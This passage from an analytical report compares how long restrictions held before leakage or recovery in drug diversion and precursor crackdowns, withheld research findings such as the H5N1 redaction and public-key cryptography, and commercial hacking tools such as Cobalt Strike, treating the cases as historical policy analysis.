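The 37 million pills cannot all count as leakage, since some of Done's patients presumably had ADHD and would have received the drug elsewhere. But the national survey would miss much of the leakage that did occur, because a patient who got Adderall after a sham assessment and took it as directed has not misused it by SAMHSA's definition. The survey's estimate of stimulant misuse stayed between 1.4% and 1.5% every year from 2021 to 2025, as one would expect if the survey hardly captured such cases.

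Done was an extreme case, but weak online prescribing goes well beyond it. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) reported that prescribing websites were flourishing without much medical oversight. In one example, an elderly man's blood pressure kept falling while his doctor adjusted his medication, until the doctor discovered that he was also taking an erectile dysfunction drug from a telehealth site. He had obtained the drug through a prescribing service that did not involve the doctor who knew his medical history.

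### Retatrutide: a copy before approval

Retatrutide is an experimental weight-loss injection from Eli Lilly. Before a regulator approves a drug, patients can usually take it lawfully only in a clinical trial, which is a tighter restriction than a prescription rule. In June 2023 Lilly published mid-stage trial results that attracted wide public interest, in which people on the highest dose lost about 24% of their body weight in 48 weeks.

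Online sellers were soon offering vials of what they called retatrutide, often labelled for research use only. The date of the first sale is unknown, but in December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several online vendors of unapproved weight-loss drugs, including retatrutide. Open sales therefore began no more than 18 months after the trial results made the drug famous. In September 2025 the FDA warned that pharmacies could not lawfully use retatrutide in the medicines they make up for individual patients. In October 2025 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, raided an illicit factory in Northampton that was producing weight-loss injection pens, including some labelled as retatrutide.

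Lilly reported its first late-stage results for the drug in December 2025, when more trials were still running and it was unapproved. The case is censored at that date if the end point is formal opening, but it had already reached the looser end point of a steady supply to anyone willing to take the risk.

This leak probably owed little to authorised holders. Trial volunteers receive small amounts under supervision, and nothing suggests that they supplied the market. Instead, manufacturers replicated the molecule independently. This happened much faster than it had with LSD, partly because a large industry was already making similar molecules and customers could find sellers online. The copies may not be adequate substitutes. A buyer has no reliable way to check the identity, dose or sterility of a vial, and the trials that showed the benefit tested Lilly's product.

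### Early leaks that stay partial

| Medicine | Start of the restriction, or of wide interest | First dated sign of use outside it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 1947, supply to psychiatrists | 1955, non-medical circles | About 8 years |
| MDMA | 1977, spread among therapists | About 1983, open sale | About 6 years |
| OxyContin | 1996, launch | Early 2000, reports of abuse | About 4 years |
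| Retatrutide | June 2023, trial results | December 2024, FDA letters | At most 18 months |

The intervals get shorter down the table, but four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the intervals do not all end at the same kind of event. The LSD date is the first known use by a small circle, while the others are dates when sales or abuse had become visible to the public or the authorities. If someone had recorded the first private use in each case, most of the intervals would be shorter. The cases are also unrepresentative, because each drug gives its users something they badly want, and illicit demand for an antibiotic or a blood-pressure tablet is much weaker.

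Demand and the number of holders seem to explain the speed of leakage better than the strictness of the rule. OxyContin was under tighter legal control than LSD was in the 1950s, but it leaked sooner. Far more patients held it, and there was an established market for opioids. Retatrutide had the strictest rule of the four and leaked fastest, because the rule did not stop manufacturers from making it without permission.

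A first leak is nevertheless a poor guide to how many people eventually get access. In the 2025 survey, nearly three decades after OxyContin's launch, about 1.3 million people, or roughly one in 220 of those aged 12 or older, misused a prescription pain reliever for the first time. That includes patients who took too much of their own medicine. In the same survey, 2.0 million people had misused a pain reliever in the past month, while 129.1 million had drunk alcohol, which anyone aged 21 or over can buy. Prescription rules do not explain the whole gap, since many people who enjoy wine have no wish to take opioids. But the rules probably explain some of it, even though millions of households keep these painkillers in a cupboard.

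Leakage can also shrink. Opioid misuse, a measure that includes a small number of heroin users, fell from 3.2% of the population in 2021 to 2.4% in 2025, and SAMHSA also found a significant decline in prescription opioid misuse alone. Some people may have switched to illegally made fentanyl. SAMHSA found no significant rise in its use from 2022 to 2025, but its survey misses many of the people most likely to have switched.

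A single survival time is a poor summary of how well a restriction on a medicine holds. OxyContin's restriction had failed by 2000 if failure means the first diversion, but it is still working in 2026 if the aim is to keep most people from taking opioids without medical advice. A forecaster should estimate the date of the first leak separately from the share of the excluded group that gets the drug each year. The date depends mostly on demand and on how many people hold the drug. The share also depends on how much each holder has to spare, which a gatekeeper can reduce by prescribing smaller amounts.

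## Comparison cases: how quickly drug supply recovers after a crackdown

A gatekeeper who discovers a leak usually tightens the rule. For example, a regulator may press doctors to prescribe fewer pills, or an AI company may ban resold accounts. Forecasters then have to estimate how long the tighter rule will keep supply down before the excluded group finds another way to get access.

Illegal drug markets provide some of the best measurements of how quickly supply recovers, because police, hospitals and laboratories record prices, purity and harm monthly. The most studied is the US market for methamphetamine, a stimulant that illegal laboratories have mostly made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Both are ingredients of cold medicines, so drug companies and pharmacies are authorised holders and the illegal laboratories are the excluded group.

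### The 1995 action against suppliers

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these ingredients. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines the market before and after the disruption.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
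| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

The crackdown worked for four months judging by price alone, but for up to a year and a half judging by purity or hospital admissions. Price alone can be misleading because a dealer who is short of supply can dilute the product instead of charging more. If a gram costs the same as before but contains half as much of the drug, the buyer is paying double for the drug itself. Price and purity should therefore be considered together when estimating when supply recovered. Hospital admissions are the better measure if the aim was to reduce harm.

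The price figure is in some doubt because *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) found no rise in the national quarterly price series in 1995. Averaging across the country could blur a brief spike, but it should not hide a tripling. The fall in use has better support. Nationally, emergency department records mentioning methamphetamine fell 31% after the 1995 rule, while mentions of other drugs rose 6%. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine dropped from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996.

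Reuter and Caulkins were commenting on a study by Cunningham and Liu of hospital admissions in three western states after federal rules on methamphetamine ingredients took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Admissions fell by between 35% and 71% after each rule, but the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. The 1995 result is the most convincing. In 1989, mentions of cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell sharply while the US and Colombian governments were attacking the cocaine trade, so the ingredient rule may have caused only part of the drop in admissions. After the 1997 rule, methamphetamine use among arrestees fell in only one of the five cities with the highest rates.

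Reuter and Caulkins also pointed out that a rule's benefit depends on how much harm it prevents before its effect fades, so the size of the first drop is a poor measure. If admissions halve overnight and then climb steadily back to their old level over 18 months, the rule has prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The burden on legitimate users and sellers may continue for as long as the rule is in force, so a rule that was worthwhile in its first year may not be worth keeping in its fifth.

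### Limits on cold medicines

Between 1988 and 2000, Congress passed four laws controlling the ingredients used to make methamphetamine, and each left some products exempt or lightly regulated. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, report that each law led makers to switch to whatever source was still unregulated. Many small laboratories ended up relying on packets of cold medicine from ordinary shops.

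From 2004 to 2006, 35 states restricted those sales by limiting how much a customer could buy and requiring shops to keep the medicine out of reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a log of purchasers. Federal limits followed in 2006.

The number of laboratories fell fast. The public radio station WRVO (2007) reported in April that laboratory seizures were down 55% in Missouri, 73% in Iowa and Kansas, and 88% in Nebraska. But the national decline had begun before most of the laws took effect, so these figures overstate the laws' effect. Dobkin and colleagues compared the change in states that had just adopted limits with the change over the same months in states that had not yet done so. By this measure, the laws cut the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production capacity by about 26%.

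The laws had no significant effect on methamphetamine use, as measured by workplace drug tests and hospital tests. The price, which averaged $49 a gram before the laws, changed by less than $3, and purity, if anything, rose slightly. Customers apparently switched to methamphetamine from other sources. The DEA had estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and that most of the rest probably came from Mexico. Those importers were already in the market and could sell more.

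Some states went further and required a prescription for the medicines, which made them a professional-only product. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and did not expect much effect on use, because production could move out of state.

The limits may have had a longer effect than the early studies could detect, but the evidence is weak. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, a medical review, credits them with a few years of declining use before the share of people using the drug rose 195% between 2010 and 2018. This trend has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the limits from that of other changes. The Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007, then fell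 significantly in 2008 and 2009 while purity rose. By 2015 a pure gram cost $66, down from $152 in 2007, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*.

How long the cold medicine limits worked therefore depends on their purpose. They reduced the number of small laboratories, which cause fires and pollution, and in 2007 there were still fewer than half as many as before 2004. But they did very little to make methamphetamine scarce.

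### Why supply comes back

Reuter and Caulkins describe how supply recovers. When ingredients become scarce, production costs and the price of the drug rise. Some people buy less or stop. But the higher price also rewards anyone who can still produce the drug, so existing suppliers expand and new ones enter. Costs stay high only until suppliers find another source of ingredients or another way to make the drug.

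Suppliers can adapt by changing their source, their location or their recipe. The methamphetamine makers who moved from one unregulated product to the next changed their source. Production moved when Mexican suppliers replaced American laboratories. Fentanyl production also moved after a Chinese production ban in 2018 created an opening for producers in Mexico, according to Dasgupta (2026) in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*. A new recipe usually takes longer, because someone has to develop it and get it working reliably.

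The price may hardly move if other suppliers can expand at about the same cost, as seems to have happened after the cold medicine limits. Steady pressure on sellers also has a poor record of raising prices. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) note in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* that an American drug dealer's risk of prison had risen at least fivefold in 25 years, while cocaine and heroin had become substantially cheaper.

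### Did fentanyl supply suffer a shock?

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, and it causes most opioid overdose deaths in the US. By Dasgupta's count, deaths from all drugs fell 40.5%, from 112,418 in the year to August 2023 to 66,937 in the year to April 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline came from a crackdown on fentanyl's ingredients.

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argue that a major disruption in supply, possibly linked to Chinese government action, sharply reduced overdose deaths from mid- or late 2023. They used US and Canadian government data and discussions among Reddit users. The purity of fentanyl powder in DEA samples fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Deaths in Canada fell at about the same time, although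 Canadian drug policy is very different.

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues tested this explanation region by region in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (September 2026). If weaker fentanyl caused deaths to fall, stronger fentanyl should have caused them to rise. The first two columns of the table show how fentanyl death rates changed while fentanyl purity in DEA data doubled and then while it halved. The last column shows fentanyl concentrations in the urine of people in addiction treatment, from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study, *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, December 2026).

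| Region | Deaths, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity doubled) | Deaths, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity halved) | Fentanyl in urine, early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% | −38% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% | −34% |
| South | −15% | −47% | −65% |
| West | +9% | −44% | About +50% |

Deaths fell in three of the four regions while measured purity doubled. Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that overdose deaths correlated more strongly with inflation and with consumer sentiment than with purity, although neither could plausibly cause overdoses as directly as purity could. Many things rose and fell together after the pandemic, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

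The timing also fits the supply explanation poorly. By Dasgupta's count, 45 states had passed their peak death rate before mid-2023, so a supply shock that began then cannot have started the decline in those states. It could still have made the decline steeper, and in every region deaths slowed most sharply in 2024.

The purity figures are unreliable, which weakens both sides. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy. This may have inflated the 2023 peak, exaggerating both the fall that Vangelov and colleagues rely on and the earlier rise that the regional test relies on. If the fentanyl that users bought did not double in strength, it is not surprising that deaths did not rise.

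The urine tests avoid this problem, and they suggest that people were taking less fentanyl or weaker fentanyl, but they don't show why. Dasgupta and colleagues list several other possible causes of the fall in deaths. Fewer people are starting to use illegal opioids, and those who do may have learned to take smaller amounts or to smoke rather than inject. Treatment and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became easier to get. Dealers in some places mixed in sedatives, which may have led people to use less.

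A disruption in supply probably contributed to the fall in deaths but does not explain all of it. Its duration varied by region. In the West, the concentration of fentanyl in urine fell 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then more than tripled by the third quarter of 2026, to about 50% above its early 2023 level. Part of the rebound probably came from powder, which is usually stronger, replacing counterfeit pills there. In the other three regions, concentrations were still below their early 2023 level after more than three years. If a shock did cause those declines, its effects have outlasted those of the 1995 action.

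*Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, published in Maryland Today by Vangelov's own university, reports that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers can still get other chemicals and use other methods.

### What makes a tightening last

A market that depends on a few suppliers is easier to disrupt. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The War on Drugs* (2009), attribute the success of the DEA's 1995 action to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that it could be repeated with cocaine or heroin. But concentration seems to explain the size of the drop in supply better than its duration. The 1995 action may have been the DEA's greatest success against a major drug, yet most of its effects faded within 18 months.

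Controls should work better on an ingredient that is hard to replace and hard to buy elsewhere. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine require large industrial plants to make, so illegal laboratories could not easily produce their own. But legal manufacturers made both in bulk for medicines, so traffickers only needed to find another seller. Controls should last longer if the ingredient has few legal uses or if they cover every country that makes it. Few countries have regulators able to enforce such controls at scale, according to Maryland Today.

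Geography also affects how quickly supply recovers, because a regulator has little power over suppliers across a border. The US shares a long land border with Mexico, which already had a methamphetamine industry when the cold medicine limits took effect.

The most useful fact for forecasting how long a tightening will last is whether anyone outside its reach already supplies the same thing. If so, as with the cold medicine limits, the forecast should assume little or no effect on supply. If not, the methamphetamine cases suggest an effect of roughly six months to two years. Forecasting a longer effect requires a specific reason why no replacement will appear, and the fentanyl case is too recent and disputed to provide one.

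## Comparison cases: research findings withheld from the public

Drug suppliers can recover from a crackdown because buyers keep coming back. A research finding needs no continuing supply, so the gatekeeper loses control once outsiders understand it. The restriction lasts until another group makes the same discovery, the people withholding the finding decide to release it, or, sometimes, spies obtain it, as Soviet agents did with American bomb designs in the 1940s. Independent discovery and voluntary release usually leave a dated publication, so their timing is easier to establish than that of a medicine's diversion.

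### Public-key cryptography, found twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message, and only the recipient has the key that unlocks it.

In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote an internal paper arguing that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, but he could not find the mathematics to make it work. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a method in November 1973. Early in 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two strangers to agree on a key. GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

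Outsiders soon made the same discoveries without any leak. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and essentially the method Williamson had found. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a system equivalent to Cocks's. GCHQ first acknowledged its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The general idea stayed restricted for almost seven years, Cocks's method for about three and a half, and Williamson's for just under three. The official announcement came 24 years after Cocks's discovery, so a forecaster who relied on that date would overstate how long the method stayed secret by a factor of about seven.

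The outsiders were quick because the problem had become obvious. Computer networks were spreading, and couriers could not deliver keys to everyone who would want to use the networks. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had begun working on the same problem in 1974. As with software flaws, the number of capable people searching seems to have mattered more than how well the holder kept the secret.

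The US government had little power to stop researchers from publishing work on cryptography. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency wrote to the engineers' professional body, the IEEE, warning that publishing such work might break arms export law. Martin Hellman took legal advice and still presented his Stanford group's work at a conference that October.

Historians know about GCHQ's head start only because the agency eventually disclosed it. It may have made other discoveries in the 1970s that nobody has repeated, and outsiders cannot count them. Three to seven years is a fair estimate of how long a secret lasts when several groups are close to finding it, but it is probably too short for secrets in general.

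### H5N1 bird flu: redaction without an access scheme

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The results suggested that a pandemic form could arise in nature, and some officials feared that the papers would help someone make one.

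Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September* recounts how scientists heard about the work at a flu conference on 12 September 2011. Because news of it was already out, only the details could still be restricted.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts advising the US government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a nonbinding request. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, NIH said officials were working on secure access to the omitted details for people with a legitimate need. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives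 on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the board had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and supported open publication.

According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), *Science* and *Nature*, the journals concerned, would consider redacted versions only if the full details could reach the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. This required an access scheme that did not yet exist.

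Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the full versions of the two H5N1 bird flu papers only with approved recipients. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They asked who would run such a system, who would qualify, and whether recipients around the world would keep the details confidential. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently health authorities needed the findings. Some also doubted that redaction would achieve much, because the teams had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

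Export law added to the problem by making it legally harder to share the details with a vetted few than to publish them to everyone. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that basic research is normally exempt from controls on technology with military uses, but only while researchers share it freely. When the two teams agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption. International experts at the board's next meeting could read the manuscripts only after the US and Dutch governments issued special licences, and only on paper copies that they had to return.

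The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's (NSABB, 2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. They also feared that withholding the findings would damage the international cooperation on which pandemic planning depends. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone cause harm, and doubted that health officials could make much use of it soon.

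The board could not choose limited sharing in that vote. Board member Michael Imperiale told NPR, in a report carried by GBH, that officials had said they could not share the details with some people and not others. Michael Osterholm, another member, objected that this left only full publication or none, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. He also called the classified security briefing useless. Some of the 12 votes may therefore reflect the lack of an access scheme as much as confidence that the details were safe. The board urged the government to create such a scheme for future papers.

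NIH accepted the recommendations on 20 April. Fouchier still needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it at the end of that month. The National Academies' timeline dates Kawaoka's paper to 2 May and Fouchier's to 22 June, 134 and 185 days after the request for redaction. Bruce Alberts, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote of more than eight months of controversy in an introduction reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012). Counting from the Malta conference gives just over nine months. Of these figures, only the 134 and 185 days measure the formal restriction.

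### The botulinum sequence: a reason that disappeared

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers because available antitoxins did not seem to work against the toxin, and they planned to withhold the sequence until a treatment existed.

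Government laboratories then tested the toxin and found that a standard antitoxin worked after all, which removed the reason for secrecy. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in December 2014, about 14 months after the restriction began. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published their full antitoxin results the following year.

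Unlike the H5N1 request, this restriction came with a condition for ending it, which concerned protection for patients. But it ended because the danger had been overestimated, which nobody had planned for. Secrecy may have delayed the correction, since few laboratories could check the claim while the authors held the sequence and the strain.

### Did redaction achieve anything?

Critics of the H5N1 request can argue that it inconvenienced scientists without protecting anyone, because both papers appeared within about six months, with their methods and data, and anyone who wanted the details only had to wait.

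The usual reply is that the delay allowed time for review, and people did use that time. The WHO held its meeting, both teams revised and clarified their manuscripts, and the advisory board heard new evidence about the virus in the field. On 29 March 2012 the US government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for potential misuse. Flu researchers also paused experiments of this kind in January 2012, planning to stop for 60 days. They resumed in January 2013, and CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reports that they did so only after concluding that the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. Collins and Fauci, who then led NIH and its infectious disease institute, welcomed the time the pause had given to consider the work's implications.

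Redaction did not cause some of the things credited to it in this reply. Researchers could have paused their experiments even if the papers had appeared on schedule, and the pause continued for seven months after the second paper was published. The US government was already drafting its oversight policy when it asked for the redactions. Normal review and revision would have caused some of the delay anyway.

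The restriction also failed to give defenders enough time to prepare. In November 2012, five months after the second paper appeared, the NSABB still judged the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread H5N1 emergency.

The restriction worked better as a temporary hold. The board opposed publication in December and recommended it in March, but it could not have withdrawn the methods once the journals had printed them. Six of the 18 members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper after seeing the new evidence, so the review could plausibly have gone the other way. The hold therefore had some value even though publication followed, but researchers and health officials who wanted the details had to wait several months.

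A restriction on a research finding will probably be short-lived if it is announced before anyone has built a way to give authorised users access. Legitimate users cannot wait indefinitely, so the gatekeeper soon has to choose between releasing the finding to everyone and suppressing it.

### Bomb designs and bomb material

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might build a bomb next. The laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a working bomb using only public sources. David Dobson and Robert Selden finished the project after a third physicist left early. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged likely to work.

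The experiment makes the task look somewhat easier than it was. The physicists described the tests they wanted and laboratory staff told them the results, whereas a real government would have had to run those tests itself. Dobson and Selden also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the early 1940s did not.

American law had treated weapon design as secret since 1946. The experiment suggests that a basic design stayed secret for 21 years at most, and probably less, since the physicists' sources had been in libraries for some time. Yet in 2026, almost 60 years after the physicists finished, only nine countries are generally thought to have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one.

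The difference lies mainly in the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that other governments can often detect. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh declared stocks and check them against the records. Some material has left official custody, but it can't be copied the way a research finding can. Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in December 1994, and most other known seizures of weapons-usable material have been much smaller.

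Pakistan's nuclear programme shows how long it can take to turn leaked knowledge into a capability. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor in the uranium enrichment industry, returned home at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan probably could not produce weapons-grade uranium until the 1980s, and it first tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to other countries, including Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a weapon.

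The restriction on nuclear material has held for about 80 years against terrorists, but less well against governments willing to spend many years and a lot of money.

### Smallpox: two authorised laboratories

Smallpox last spread naturally in 1977. Dozens of laboratories had kept samples of the virus, and in 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died after catching it from a laboratory sample. Most laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since 1984 only two have had international permission to keep the virus. One is the CDC in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved its collection to a research centre near Novosibirsk. The World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, has repeatedly put off a decision to destroy both collections.

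The restriction has now lasted 42 years, though its record is imperfect. In July 2014 US government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington, and tests showed that some of the virus was still alive. The official list of holders had been wrong for 30 years, but the restriction held because nobody with bad intentions opened the box. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the programme had produced smallpox in large quantities during the 1980s. If so, the restriction did not prevent an authorised country from misusing what it held.

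Unlike enriched uranium or a box of tablets, the smallpox virus can multiply, so someone who stole a vial could make more of it, much as they could copy a stolen computer file. The restriction has lasted because the virus no longer exists in nature and has very few authorised holders, each under heavy guard.

| What was restricted | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Duration | How it ended |
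|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | Independent discovery |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | 1977 | About 3.5 years | Independent discovery |
| Basic bomb design | 1946 | April 1967 or earlier | At most 21 years | Worked out from public sources |
| H5N1 details | December 2011 | May and June 2012 | 134 and 185 days | Board reversed its advice |
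| Botulinum sequence | October 2013 | December 2014 | About 14 months | Reason for secrecy disappeared |
| Smallpox stocks | 1984 | Still in force | 42 years so far | |
| Nuclear material, against terrorists | 1940s | Still in force | About 80 years so far | |

These are well-known cases, so their average would mean little. The nuclear case is a better comparison because it includes both a design and a material needed for the same weapon. Physicists could recreate the design within about two decades, while the material is still under control almost six decades after that. Smallpox is a looser comparison because nobody seriously tried to keep the virus's genome secret. Scientists published it in the early 1990s, while the stored samples stayed in two places.

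An idea becomes easier to rediscover as science advances and more people train in the field. A material can also become easier to make, but its makers still need equipment, and a gatekeeper can watch for purchases. Control of the material weakens when equipment becomes less of an obstacle. Laboratories can now order long pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers, and in 2015 a WHO advisory group concluded that advances in making DNA had increased the risk of smallpox returning. Preventing its return now depends partly on the companies that check DNA orders, as well as on guarding the two official stocks of the virus.

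### The IBBIS scheme for sensitive data

In a paper published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, of Microsoft, and colleagues reported that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software used for those checks missed. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the project began in late 2023, and the researchers worked confidentially for 10 months with partners, including DNA suppliers, to test and improve the software. They delayed publication until most users had adopted the improvements.

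The project therefore restricted access to give defenders time to act, and its gatekeepers lifted the restriction after about two years, once the defenders had done so. The H5N1 teams could not have done the same, because no one could update the world's flu defences the way a supplier updates its software.

Some of the data and code stayed restricted after publication. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts had disagreed about how much to release. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. Microsoft and its partners settled on tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds the restricted material and handles requests for it.

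Researchers may apply by giving their identity, their affiliation and what they plan to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and working software. Before IBBIS sends them anything, approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

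The scheme settles several questions that the 2012 Geneva meeting could not, such as who would run it and who would qualify. Its designers also had an easier job, because they built it before publication, without two governments and two journals waiting for a decision, and wanted to share the material with researchers who would ask for it rather than with every health authority that might need to act. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage information of this kind.

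Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, modelled on a Stanford study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. But the rules allow for declassification when the risks subside, so the restrictions could end before the funding does. The scheme is still growing. In July, Wittmann and colleagues placed the supplementary data from a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), under the same arrangement.

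Others want to use the same approach more widely. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two proposals from early 2026. One covers biological data, and the other, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the non-profit NTI, covers biological AI tools.

The IBBIS scheme is only 14 months old, which is too short a time to show how long its restrictions will last. The non-disclosure agreements may deter approved researchers from passing on the files, but IBBIS cannot recall a file that someone has already shared. The findings will probably get out sooner through independent discovery than through a leak. Protein-design tools are widely available, and outsiders know from the published paper that the weakness existed, which gives them a strong hint about where to look. Outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's methods after about three years without any such hint. Another group could plausibly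 reproduce the main findings sooner than that, while the original files remain private for much longer. Whether this matters will depend on how many DNA suppliers still use software without the improvements.

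## Comparison cases: hacking tools sold or kept for professionals

Some of the material that IBBIS holds back is working software, which an approved researcher could copy for someone else in seconds. The closest precedents are two hacking tools, Cobalt Strike and EternalBlue. Cobalt Strike's maker sold it only to customers it had checked, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept EternalBlue secret. Both tools reached unauthorized users, but at different speeds and with different consequences.

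### Cobalt Strike: about three years to criminal supply

Organisations often pay specialists to attack their networks and find the weak points before a criminal does. Cobalt Strike, which the American company Strategic Cyber began selling in 2012, helps specialists simulate these attacks. The specialist runs a control server that sends instructions to a small program on each computer in the exercise.

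The company that sold Cobalt Strike knew the tool could do harm, so it vetted buyers and charged high fees, according to *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers* by the security company Recorded Future. But it also offered a trial version for immediate download. Someone cracked the trial, altering it to run without a licence, and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web markets, where people could get the tool without being vetted by the company.

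The date of the first cracked copy is unclear. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) traces the reputation of pirated copies as criminals' "go-to" tool for breaking into networks to the mid-2010s. On that dating, criminals had a steady supply about three years after launch, and the first unauthorised use presumably came sooner. The legal version came with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to adopt it.

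The tool spread to ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, and to government-backed groups. The NCA found it in investigations of Ryuk and Conti, two major ransomware operations. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) names four groups linked to China that have used it.

The best measure of Cobalt Strike's spread comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for the victims. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the company found Cobalt Strike in 24% of its investigations in 2020 and 28% in 2021, and found it more often than any other malicious software in every year from 2020 to 2024. Victims call in Mandiant for serious break-ins, so the share among all attacks was probably lower.

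Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike are usually older versions, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*. Paying customers therefore still had a better product than the criminals did, but the old versions were good enough for theft and extortion.

Two other commercial tools, Brute Ratel and Venom, also leaked onto criminal forums. Recorded Future lists both among the 20 security tools it found on the most servers in 2025. These cases are known failures, so they cannot show how often such products leak.

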